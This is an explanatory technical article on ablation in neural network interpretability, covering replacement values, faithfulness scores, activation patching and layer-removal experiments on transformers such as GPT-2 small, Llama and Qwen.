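# Ablation for measuring the importance of neural network components: methods and faithfulness

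## What ablation is and what it is meant to measure

Ablation investigates what a component of a trained neural network does by removing it. A researcher replaces the component's output with a value that carries less information about the input, or none, runs the rest of the network unchanged, and compares its behaviour with that of the intact network. A large drop in performance suggests that the component is important, while little change suggests that it is dispensable. Either conclusion can be wrong, because of the network itself or because of how the researcher ran the test.

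"Ablation" has a second use in machine learning. In a paper that proposes a new system, an "ablation study" usually compares the system with and without a new module to show that the module improves the results. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this practice, which justifies a design choice, from ablation used to study how a finished model works internally. Pruning also removes parts of a network, but its purpose is to make the network smaller and faster while keeping its behavior the same.

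### From brains to networks

Ablation comes from neuroscience. In the nineteenth century the French physician Marie Jean Pierre Flourens damaged chosen parts of animals' nervous systems and recorded which behaviours disappeared, a method that *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* credits him with pioneering. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke then linked particular impairments in people to localized brain damage. In the twentieth century Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue including most of his hippocampus. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that lesion evidence is appealing because it is causal. However, patients may have had other impairments before the lesion, and brains adapt to damage.

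An experimenter can disable a single unit of a neural network exactly, restore it, and rerun the same inputs. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They disabled one unit at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. Disabling one unit in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4. Disabling a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%, so whether that unit helps or hurts depends on which digits are counted.

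### The parts of a transformer

Most current work on ablation concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. The model's layers then run in order, each adding something to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries each layer's output to all later layers but does no processing of its own.

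A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give to the current position and each earlier one, takes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the components that move information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down to the size of the stream. The numbers in this larger set are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

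Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the effect of layer *i* as a single sum:

stream after layer *i* = stream before layer *i* + attention output + MLP output

Skipping a layer is equivalent to setting the outputs of its two blocks to zero, because in both cases the residual stream passes through the layer unchanged. The later layers still run, but their outputs change too because the stream lacks the skipped layer's contribution. The measured damage therefore includes the loss of whatever later layers would have done with the missing information.

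Experiments in image recognition showed how much this bypass matters before transformers existed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, took a trained 110-layer residual network, whose blocks compute y = x + f(x), and deleted one block at a time, leaving y = x. Apart from a few blocks that shrink the image, no deletion noticeably changed performance. They did the same to a 15-layer network of the older VGG type, which has no bypass, and deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance. They explain the difference by counting paths. In a residual network with *n* blocks, the signal can go through or around each block, so there are 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks. Transformers also have the bypass, so if one still performs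 well after losing a layer, that alone is weak evidence that the layer was doing nothing.

### A standard test case

Many ablation experiments use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, in which a model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry out something like this procedure in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The intact model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

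GPT-2 small is tiny and old by current standards, but researchers still use the IOI task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, include it among the six tasks on which they test newer models. The task is appealing partly for practical reasons, since each sentence has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, and the names can be swapped without changing anything else.

### The ablation effect and the choices inside it

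Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the quantity that nearly all of these studies measure, in one form or another:

ablation effect = P(ablated model) − P(intact model)

P is any measure of performance, and whether harm shows up as a negative or positive effect depends on the measure. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the effect is −0.30. If loss rises from 2.0 to 2.7, the effect is +0.7.

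The formula leaves most of the experiment open. The component may be a neuron, a head, an MLP block, a whole layer, or a single connection between two of these. The replacement value may be zero, an average, or the component's output on some other input, and this choice alone can change the result severalfold. The ablation may apply at some token positions or at all of them. Wang and colleagues treat a head at one position as a different unit from the same head at another, so they can remove its output at "John" and keep its output at "store". Removing the head everywhere is a much larger intervention. The ablation can also cover one layer or ten consecutive layers, early or late in the network. Finally, the experimenter has to choose P.

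Li and Janson compute P by scoring the ablated model against the intact model's own predictions. It is more common to score it against the correct answers. The two methods differ where the intact model is wrong, because an ablation that corrects a mistake improves the score against the correct answers but worsens the score against the model's own predictions. Li and Janson's choice seems better for studying what the model computes, including its mistakes.

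Even when all the choices in an ablation experiment are settled, it tests only a limited hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that a causal model can express the experiment with just three variables: an input, an output, and an on/off switch for the ablated part. Such a model can represent that the part matters, but not what it does.

### Metrics

Five measures recur in this literature.

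- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top answer is correct.
- Loss is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct token), so it is zero only for a model that is always certain and always right.
- Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss; a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even pick among eight tokens.
- KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the intact model's whole output distribution *p* with the ablated model's distribution *q*, by summing *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens; it is zero when the two are identical.
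- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, in the example above Mary minus John.

These metrics can disagree about the same ablation. Suppose removing a head cuts the logit difference on one IOI sentence from 3.5 to 0.5. Most of the model's margin is gone, but Mary still has a higher logit than John, so accuracy between the two names doesn't change. Suppose that on a harder sentence, removing another head takes the difference from 0.3 to −0.1. This change is far smaller, but it flips the answer, so accuracy on that sentence drops from 100% to 0%. Probabilities distort the effect differently, because the same change in logit difference moves them less when the model is already confident. If the two names are the only possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right one from 50% to 88% when the difference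 starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict. The paper's reason is that components add vectors to the residual stream and logits are a nearly linear function of the stream, so a component's contribution changes the logits by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. However, the logit difference can grow just because the wrong answer's logit fell. If the model favours the wrong answer at the start of an experiment, any damage that flattens its output will raise the logit difference and look like an improvement. KL divergence registers every change in the output distribution, which is a drawback when some of those changes have no bearing on the task.

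### Ablation and activation patching

Activation patching is closely related to ablation. The researcher copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual workflow as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer. The third repeats the corrupted prompt with selected activations from the clean run pasted in. If the clean answer returns, the pasted activations carried the information missing from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The reverse, noising, pastes corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones disrupt the clean answer.

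In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, so ablating a component harms the output if the component matters for *any* of these. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed, so only components that handle the landmark should show an effect. They recommend patching over ablation in most situations for this reason. Li and Janson are less keen on patching because a good pair of prompts has to match almost token for token, someone must design new pairs for each task, and suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviours.

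The terminology is inconsistent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, uses "activation patching" broadly enough to include setting activations to zero. "Noising" is another name for resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation can test whether part of a model is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The part is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Researchers usually test sufficiency on a circuit, a subset of components or connections that they believe to be responsible for a behaviour. They keep the circuit and ablate its complement, meaning the rest of the model.

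Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two logic gates. In an AND gate, component C produces the right output only if A and B both work. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back because B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, C needs only one of A and B. Corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works, so A looks unnecessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. Removing components one at a time therefore finds every component of the AND gate but misses both inputs of the OR gate.

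Real networks contain both patterns. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts written like simple children's stories, each built from individual neurons. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 reproduced at least 95% of the full model's performance on their own. Removing those neurons cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, then, a small circuit was enough to produce the right word, but removing it left a substantial part of that word's probability intact.

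Neuroscientists met the same obstacle. Genon and colleagues recount that researchers once hoped to find brain regions that were both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using lesions to test necessity and brain imaging to test sufficiency. They lost that hope when it became clear that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, in which case there may be no such region.

Sufficiency also has slightly different meanings in patching and in circuit tests. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If we patch the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run, the model predicts "Prize" again, because that activation already contains the result of the head's copying. If we instead keep only the neuron and ablate the rest of the model, including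 the head, the neuron has nothing to combine. The neuron is therefore sufficient in the patching sense but does not work as a circuit on its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats a successful patch as evidence that an experimenter can control the behaviour from that place, though other places may work too.

### The faithfulness score

To put a number on sufficiency, researchers calculate how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps. The version that Mueller and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both use is

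faithfulness score = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(intact) − m(all ablated))

where m is the chosen metric, often the logit difference, and "all ablated" means the model with every component under study replaced. Say the intact model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.5. The score is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. A circuit that scores 0 does no better than the fully ablated model, and one that scores 1 matches the intact model on m.

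We can also use the formula to test the rest of the model by ablating the circuit, keeping its complement, and replacing m(circuit) with the complement's score. If the complement scores 1.0, the formula gives 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. Arora and colleagues call this number completeness, which is somewhat confusing because the ideal value is 0, meaning that none of the measured behavior remains without the circuit.

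Other papers define faithfulness differently, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. Wang and colleagues don't subtract a baseline. They find a gap of 0.46 between the intact model and their circuit, out of a logit difference of 3.56, and conclude that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. By their method, the circuit in the worked example would score 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%. It would still score 83% if the fully ablated model scored 2.0, although the normalised score would drop to 0.5. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, so a perfect score is 0.

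A faithfulness score can also exceed 1, because some components push against the correct answer and a circuit without them outperforms the full model. Mueller and colleagues trace this to the use of one name for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it in either direction. They propose a separate measure for each. Both start by plotting the faithfulness score against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and the line at 1 grows with any departure from the model, in either direction, and is more relevant to understanding how the model works.

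### Faithfulness in the wider sense

Faithfulness also has an older, broader meaning outside this formula. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation. Applied to ablation, a claim that a component is important is faithful if it is true of the model's own computation. The faithfulness score is one piece of evidence for such a claim, but the claim can be false when the score is high or true when it is low.

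Wang and colleagues give a case in which correct ablation measurements can lead to wrong conclusions about a model. The model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Keeping only the first circuit gives a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but it would be false, or at best half true, to conclude that the model solves the task using that circuit, because the second is running too. Removing only the first circuit gives an ablation effect of zero, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the circuit contributes nothing.

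Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains and will differ from it on some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and to stop treating a single counterexample as a refutation.

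## Choosing the replacement value: six methods compared on one task

Suppose a component outputs 5 + *s*, where *s* is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network's output equals the component's output. If we replace the component's output with zero, the network's output changes by 6 on half of the inputs and by 4 on the rest, so the mean squared change is (36 + 16)/2 = 26. If we replace it with the component's output on another randomly drawn input, the two values agree half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so the mean squared change is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If we replace it with the component's mean, 5, the network's output always changes by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. No other constant gives a smaller mean squared change, since a constant *a* gives 1 + (5 − *a*)².

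The sign of *s* is the only information this component carries about the input. All three replacements remove it, yet the measured importance ranges from 1 to 26. Under zero ablation, 25 of the 26 comes from removing the constant 5, which is the same for every input. Under resampling, the extra importance comes from inserting the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than inserting no sign.

Li and Janson compared six replacement values on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. With each value, they ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions.

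### The six values

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over the task's prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn independently from the same dataset.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the words that matter for the task. For IOI, this is the same sentence with other random names.
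- Counterfactual-mean ablation uses its average output over such matched prompts.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss.

Li and Janson compute the mean separately for each token position, from 20,000 samples. But IOI prompts differ in length, and if only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, which completely identifies the prompt. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt into one mean. They also leave the first position unchanged under zero ablation. It holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when nothing else in the sentence gives a strong signal.

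Zero, mean, resample, counterfactual-mean and optimal ablation all replace a component's value with one that is statistically independent of the current input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value still carries information about them. Adding Gaussian noise to a component, a technique best known from work on factual recall, is also partial, because the result still depends on the original value.

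### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component supplied and later layers needed. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement value may fit a different input, so later layers process the sentence as if it were that input. Or it may conflict with the information in the remaining components, giving later layers a combination that did not occur in training and that they may handle badly.

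They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The intact model gives the right label a probability of 1 on both. If we could remove only the component's information, a sensible model would give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead paste in the component's value from the other input, the model loses the same information but gives the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

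Every total ablation deletes everything the component conveys about the input, so on Li and Janson's account, any difference between two total ablations must come from spoofing. They want importance to reflect deletion alone, so they look for the total ablation that does the least damage.

The mean is a natural candidate. Li and Janson show that it is the best constant when the loss is squared distance and the later computation is linear in the component's output, as in the opening example. Most later computation in a transformer is not linear. Suppose we add a step to that example which subtracts 5 from the component's output and squares the result. The network's output is now 1 whatever the sign of *s*, so the component's information is useless and a good measure of importance should be zero. The constants 4 and 6 both give zero, and so does resampling. The mean gives an output of 0 in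 place of 1, a squared change of 1, because 5 is a value that the component never produces. (Zero ablation gives an output of 25 and a squared change of 576.)

Some real neurons have activations that cluster around two separate peaks, neither at zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots one such neuron from the language model RoBERTa.

### The smallest possible gap

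The proof that optimal ablation does the least damage takes only a few steps. Because Li and Janson score against the intact model's own predictions, the intact model has a loss of zero and the ablation effect is simply the ablated model's loss, which they call the ablation loss gap. For any constant *a*, let

g(*a*) = average loss over all inputs when the component's output is *a*

The optimal constant *a*\* is the one that minimises g. Now take any total ablation and call its replacement value *A*, which may be random. Consider only the cases where *A* happens to equal some particular *a*. Because *A* is independent of the input, the inputs in those cases have the same distribution as the whole dataset, so their average loss is g(*a*). The gap for the whole method is therefore the average of g(*A*) over the possible values of *A*. None of those values of g is below g(*a*\*), so their average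 isn't either:

gap(optimal) = g(*a*\*) ≤ average of g(*A*) = gap(any total ablation)

The argument requires *A* to be independent of the input. If *A* depends on the input, as in counterfactual ablation, the inputs for which *A* equals *a* may be unusual, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the optimal gap.

No formula gives *a*\*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They freeze the model's weights, start the constant at the component's mean, run a batch of prompts, and compute how a small change in each entry of the constant would change the loss. They move the constant slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. For attention heads, they adjust the vector inside the head, before the head's output matrix maps it to the residual stream. Otherwise the constant could add a vector to the stream that the head could never produce. The search may stop short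 of the true minimum, which would make the reported "optimal" gap somewhat too large.

### Results on the IOI task

Li and Janson compare the other methods against counterfactual ablation. Only the names change between matched prompts, so the inserted value should rarely clash with the rest of the sentence. They consider this method the best earlier estimate of deletion where suitable prompts exist. The table gives their results across the 156 components. The last column gives the ratio of the optimal gap to each method's gap for the median component.

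| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Mean gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation measures nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling between five and six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. If Li and Janson's account is right, spoofing makes up about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation measures at a typical component.

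The rankings matter more for many purposes, because researchers often only want to know which components to look at first. Zero ablation's ranking clearly agrees least with the yardstick. Mean and resample ablation agree with it about equally well even though resampling does more damage, which suggests that much of the extra damage is spread fairly evenly over the components.

In the table, the mean optimal gap is about an eighth of the mean counterfactual gap, but for the median component the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap. A small number of components must therefore account for most of the difference between the means. These are probably the components with the largest effects, and for them the choice between two apparently similar methods matters a great deal.

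Agreement with counterfactual ablation also can't show that optimal ablation is the better of the two methods. Li and Janson base that claim on tests of whole circuits, in which optimal ablation gives the smaller gap even though it deletes at least as much information.

### Values the network never sees

A common objection to zero ablation is that it puts the network in a state that no real input produces. If a component's output is always near 5, later layers never had to handle 0 during training, and their response to it may have little to do with how they normally work. *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations of neural networks, makes this objection to both zero and mean ablation and prefers resampling. Mueller and colleagues cite a similar argument for counterfactual inputs, which set a component only to values it takes on some input.

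A value can be realistic on its own but unrealistic in combination with others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this geometrically. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*. If we combine the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point, we get a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same thing can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Similarly, when we resample one attention head, its new output is natural on its own, but it comes from a different sentence than the other heads' outputs, so the combination may be unrealistic.

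Li and Janson go further, arguing that a neuron's value is usually almost fixed by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it produces a combination that the network would never produce by itself. If this were enough to discredit an ablation, it would discredit almost all of them. They think the better test is whether later layers respond to the new value as though it carried information. Grant and colleagues similarly call a departure from natural activations harmless when it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if a weight matrix *W* sends a vector *v* to zero, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* to the activation *h* doesn't change the result. A natural value can still do great harm, as in the classifier with two inputs.

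So the strength of the objection to zero ablation depends on the component. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of the attention neurons they examined have activations centred on zero. For these neurons, zero is a typical value. The objection is much stronger for a component with a large constant output.

### Is the least damage the right measure?

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could have done the task without the component's information. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may be impossible to prove any one definition of importance correct, and theirs has at least two awkward consequences.

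An optimised constant can supply a default answer. Suppose one component alone decides between "yes" and "no", and the intact model answers with certainty, giving "yes" on 95% of the prompts and "no" on the rest. With the best constant in place of the component's output, the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% on every prompt, for an average loss of 0.20. If "yes" and "no" prompts were equally common, the average loss would be 0.69. The lower figure is in a sense correct, because a component that nearly always conveys the same thing conveys little. But the loss is 3.0 on the prompts where the answer should be "no", and a researcher who wants to know what produces that answer would be wrong to dismiss the component because of its low average.

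The names in IOI vary, so no constant can supply the right one, but a constant could raise the probability of names in general. For example, a head might signal that the next word should be a person's name. Every IOI prompt ends where a name belongs, so this signal is the same throughout the dataset. Optimal ablation can supply the same signal with a constant, which would make the head look unimportant even though the task depends on it.

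Optimal ablation can also hide a model's dependence on a component by bringing out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. Li and Janson concede that this may happen, especially where several paths lead to the same answer. They doubt that it happens often with complex tasks, since a model that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting its capacity. That is not very reassuring, because Pochinkov and colleagues describe redundant circuits as common even in transformers whose training did nothing to encourage them.

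Grant and colleagues show a detour in a network small enough to check by hand. Three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to the activations of two class B inputs. The network now classifies both as class A, as expected if the added vector represented that class. For one of them, though, the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. Someone looking only at the output would take this as confirmation of how the network normally recognises class A.

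Their example concerns patching, but the risk seems greater for optimal ablation, which searches for whatever value best preserves the output and has no term that penalises an unnatural route. This is hard to detect in a real network because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, there is no ground truth about which interventions work for the right reason.

Li and Janson tested a cruder version of the worry, that well-chosen constants might let any set of parts perform the task. They kept random sets of 400 to 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, ablated the rest, and optimised the constants. The loss on IOI was 2.72, against 0.18 for circuits selected by a search algorithm. On a second task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03. They cut the training of the constants short in both cases, but a smaller trial suggested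 that more training would not have helped the random sets much. Constants evidently can't create the behaviour from arbitrary parts. This is weaker evidence about ablating a single component, because the other 155 still work and could offer many more ways to perform the task without it.

### Matching the value to the question

In an online exchange titled *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one participant suggests that we can tell which kind of ablation to use once our question is clear enough. The participant argues for zero ablation if we want to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. In the opening example, someone rebuilding the network would have to supply the 5 as well as the sign. The answer of 26 is then correct, and Li and Janson's label of spoofing for the other 25 seems strained, since nothing has misled the network about the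 input. Zero ablation would similarly reveal the name-signalling head's contribution, though possibly mixed with damage from the unfamiliar value.

Zero and mean ablation can also be used to shrink a model. Zero ablation of a head is the same as deleting it, and mean ablation is the same as replacing it with a fixed vector, which takes far less storage and computation than the head. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for one task. If the aim is a smaller model, the ablation effect directly measures how much performance is lost by making the change.

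Zero is also easier to justify in networks trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. Later layers learn to treat zero as missing information, so Li and Janson accept zero ablation as an accurate measure of deletion in these networks. They advise against retraining a network with dropout just to make this possible. Retraining changes the model under study, and dropout tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one look less important.

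Mean ablation is easy to run because one pass over the data gives the averages for every component, with no prompts to match or constants to train. It also doesn't push the model towards any one alternative answer, whereas a resampled value may. Resampling, unlike the mean or the optimal constant, tests the stricter hypothesis that a component makes no difference to a task. If that is true, the component's value from any other prompt should work as well as its own. Harm from a swap therefore counts against the hypothesis, even if a carefully chosen constant would have done no harm.

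Counterfactual ablation is best for isolating one distinction, but which distinction it isolates depends on the prompts the researcher chooses. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the matched IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Some prompts are also hard to align token by token. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city in the country of" becomes "Paris is not a city in the country of", and the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Patching activations from the second prompt into the first would then insert the activation for "a" where the model is processing "city".

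The same kind of mismatch affects resampling. The prompts for the years task all follow one template, so two random prompts agree at most positions. The IOI prompts have several sentence structures. Resampling caused relatively little loss on the years task and much more on IOI, which fits the idea that clashing information causes much of the damage.

The main drawback of optimal ablation is that each component needs its own training run. Li and Subramani take a simpler precaution that other studies could copy. They use zero ablation for their main experiments, note that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeat the experiments with mean ablation to check whether their findings depend on the choice of zero.

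### Other tests of the replacement value

Pochinkov and colleagues propose a seventh value, the peak, which is each neuron's most common value. They reason that a neuron rests at some level when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that ablation harms a model both by removing information and by adding noise when it moves the neuron away from that level. This is close to Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing. The peak is not always the optimal constant. In the opening example it would be 4 or 6, and either gives a mean squared change of 2, twice that of the mean. If we add the squaring step, the peak is optimal instead of the mean.

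They tested it by ablating randomly selected attention neurons in four models. In Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact, ablating half of these neurons reduced accuracy to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Three kinds of resampling reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. In an image model, the peak, mean and zero were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, the peak was best with half of the neurons ablated, but zero and the mean both gave higher accuracy with 90% ablated. No value was best in every test, and the three constants are often nearly the same because most of the neurons centre on zero.

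Resampling looks worse in this study than it did on IOI, partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Li and Janson took theirs from other prompts for the same task, so the replacements should conflict less with the activations left unchanged.

Mueller and colleagues later compared mean, optimal and counterfactual values for finding IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuits' distances from the full model's behaviour were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.03 respectively, where lower is better. However, the team scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which gave circuits found with counterfactual values an advantage.

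Rankings may disagree even more when the components are smaller. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) scored features in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching without running every patch. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. The attribution patching scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact activation patching on 1,000 features. Their correlation was 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, the latter too low to distinguish from no correlation.

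All three figures compare an exact measurement with the same gradient estimate, and none compares ablation with patching directly, so they don't show that zero and mean ablation miss features that patching finds. The reported *p*-value of 0.01 for a correlation of 0.36 implies a sample of only about 50 features, which is too few to say whether zero or mean ablation agrees better with the estimate. The estimate multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient, which is how one would predict the effect of setting that feature to zero. One would therefore expect it to match zero ablation rather well, so the low figure may be due as much to the small sample, or to the non-linearity of the later layers, as to the replacement value.

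## Removing one layer at a time: mathematical reasoning and factual recall

When researchers remove a whole layer, they nearly always replace its output with zeros, because this is the same as skipping the layer. Early experiments of this kind suggested that most layers are dispensable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a test in which only the first layer of a transformer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

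Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for this view in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They tested five families of models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared the predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of general text. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, and swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one. Losing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the last layers were more sensitive than the middle ones. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layers assemble tokens into words and names, the middle layers build up features of the text, later layers turn these into candidate predictions, and the last few suppress the poor candidates. They attribute the robustness of the later-middle layers to overlapping pathways, which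 mean that no single layer there is essential.

More recent perplexity measurements are consistent with this. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that when 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B were removed one at a time, perplexity rose by less than 0.5 for 21 of them.

These figures are averages over ordinary text, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Suppose only one token in 200 depends on a layer, and skipping that layer raises the loss on each such token by 4. The average loss rises by 0.02, which takes a perplexity of 8 to about 8.16. If those tokens are the results of calculations, the model may now get every calculation wrong.

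### Critical layers for mathematics

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, looked for layers like this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28. They tested four variants of each model:

- the base model, fresh from pre-training on general text;
- an instruction-tuned model, with further training in following requests;
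- a distilled model, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

The models answered 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the 500 harder problems in MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They had to write out an answer to each one.

Nepal and colleagues removed a layer by setting all the weights and biases of its attention and MLP blocks to zero. Each block ends by multiplying its result by an output matrix, so zeroing that matrix alone makes the block add nothing to the residual stream. Their formula for the result includes an extra normalisation step, but Llama and Qwen normalise only the copy of the stream that each block reads, so the stream itself should pass through the zeroed layer unchanged.

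Skipping layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, had a drastic effect on mathematics. Removing critical layers cut accuracy by 60–80%, in some cases to near-random levels, which is far more than sampling error could produce. The layers around Qwen's layer 23 also mattered, though less. On TriviaQA the worst single removal cost only 10–30%, and no layer stood out. (The earliest layers are a separate case. Without layer 1 of Qwen, or either of the first two layers of Llama, the models could not produce coherent text at all.)

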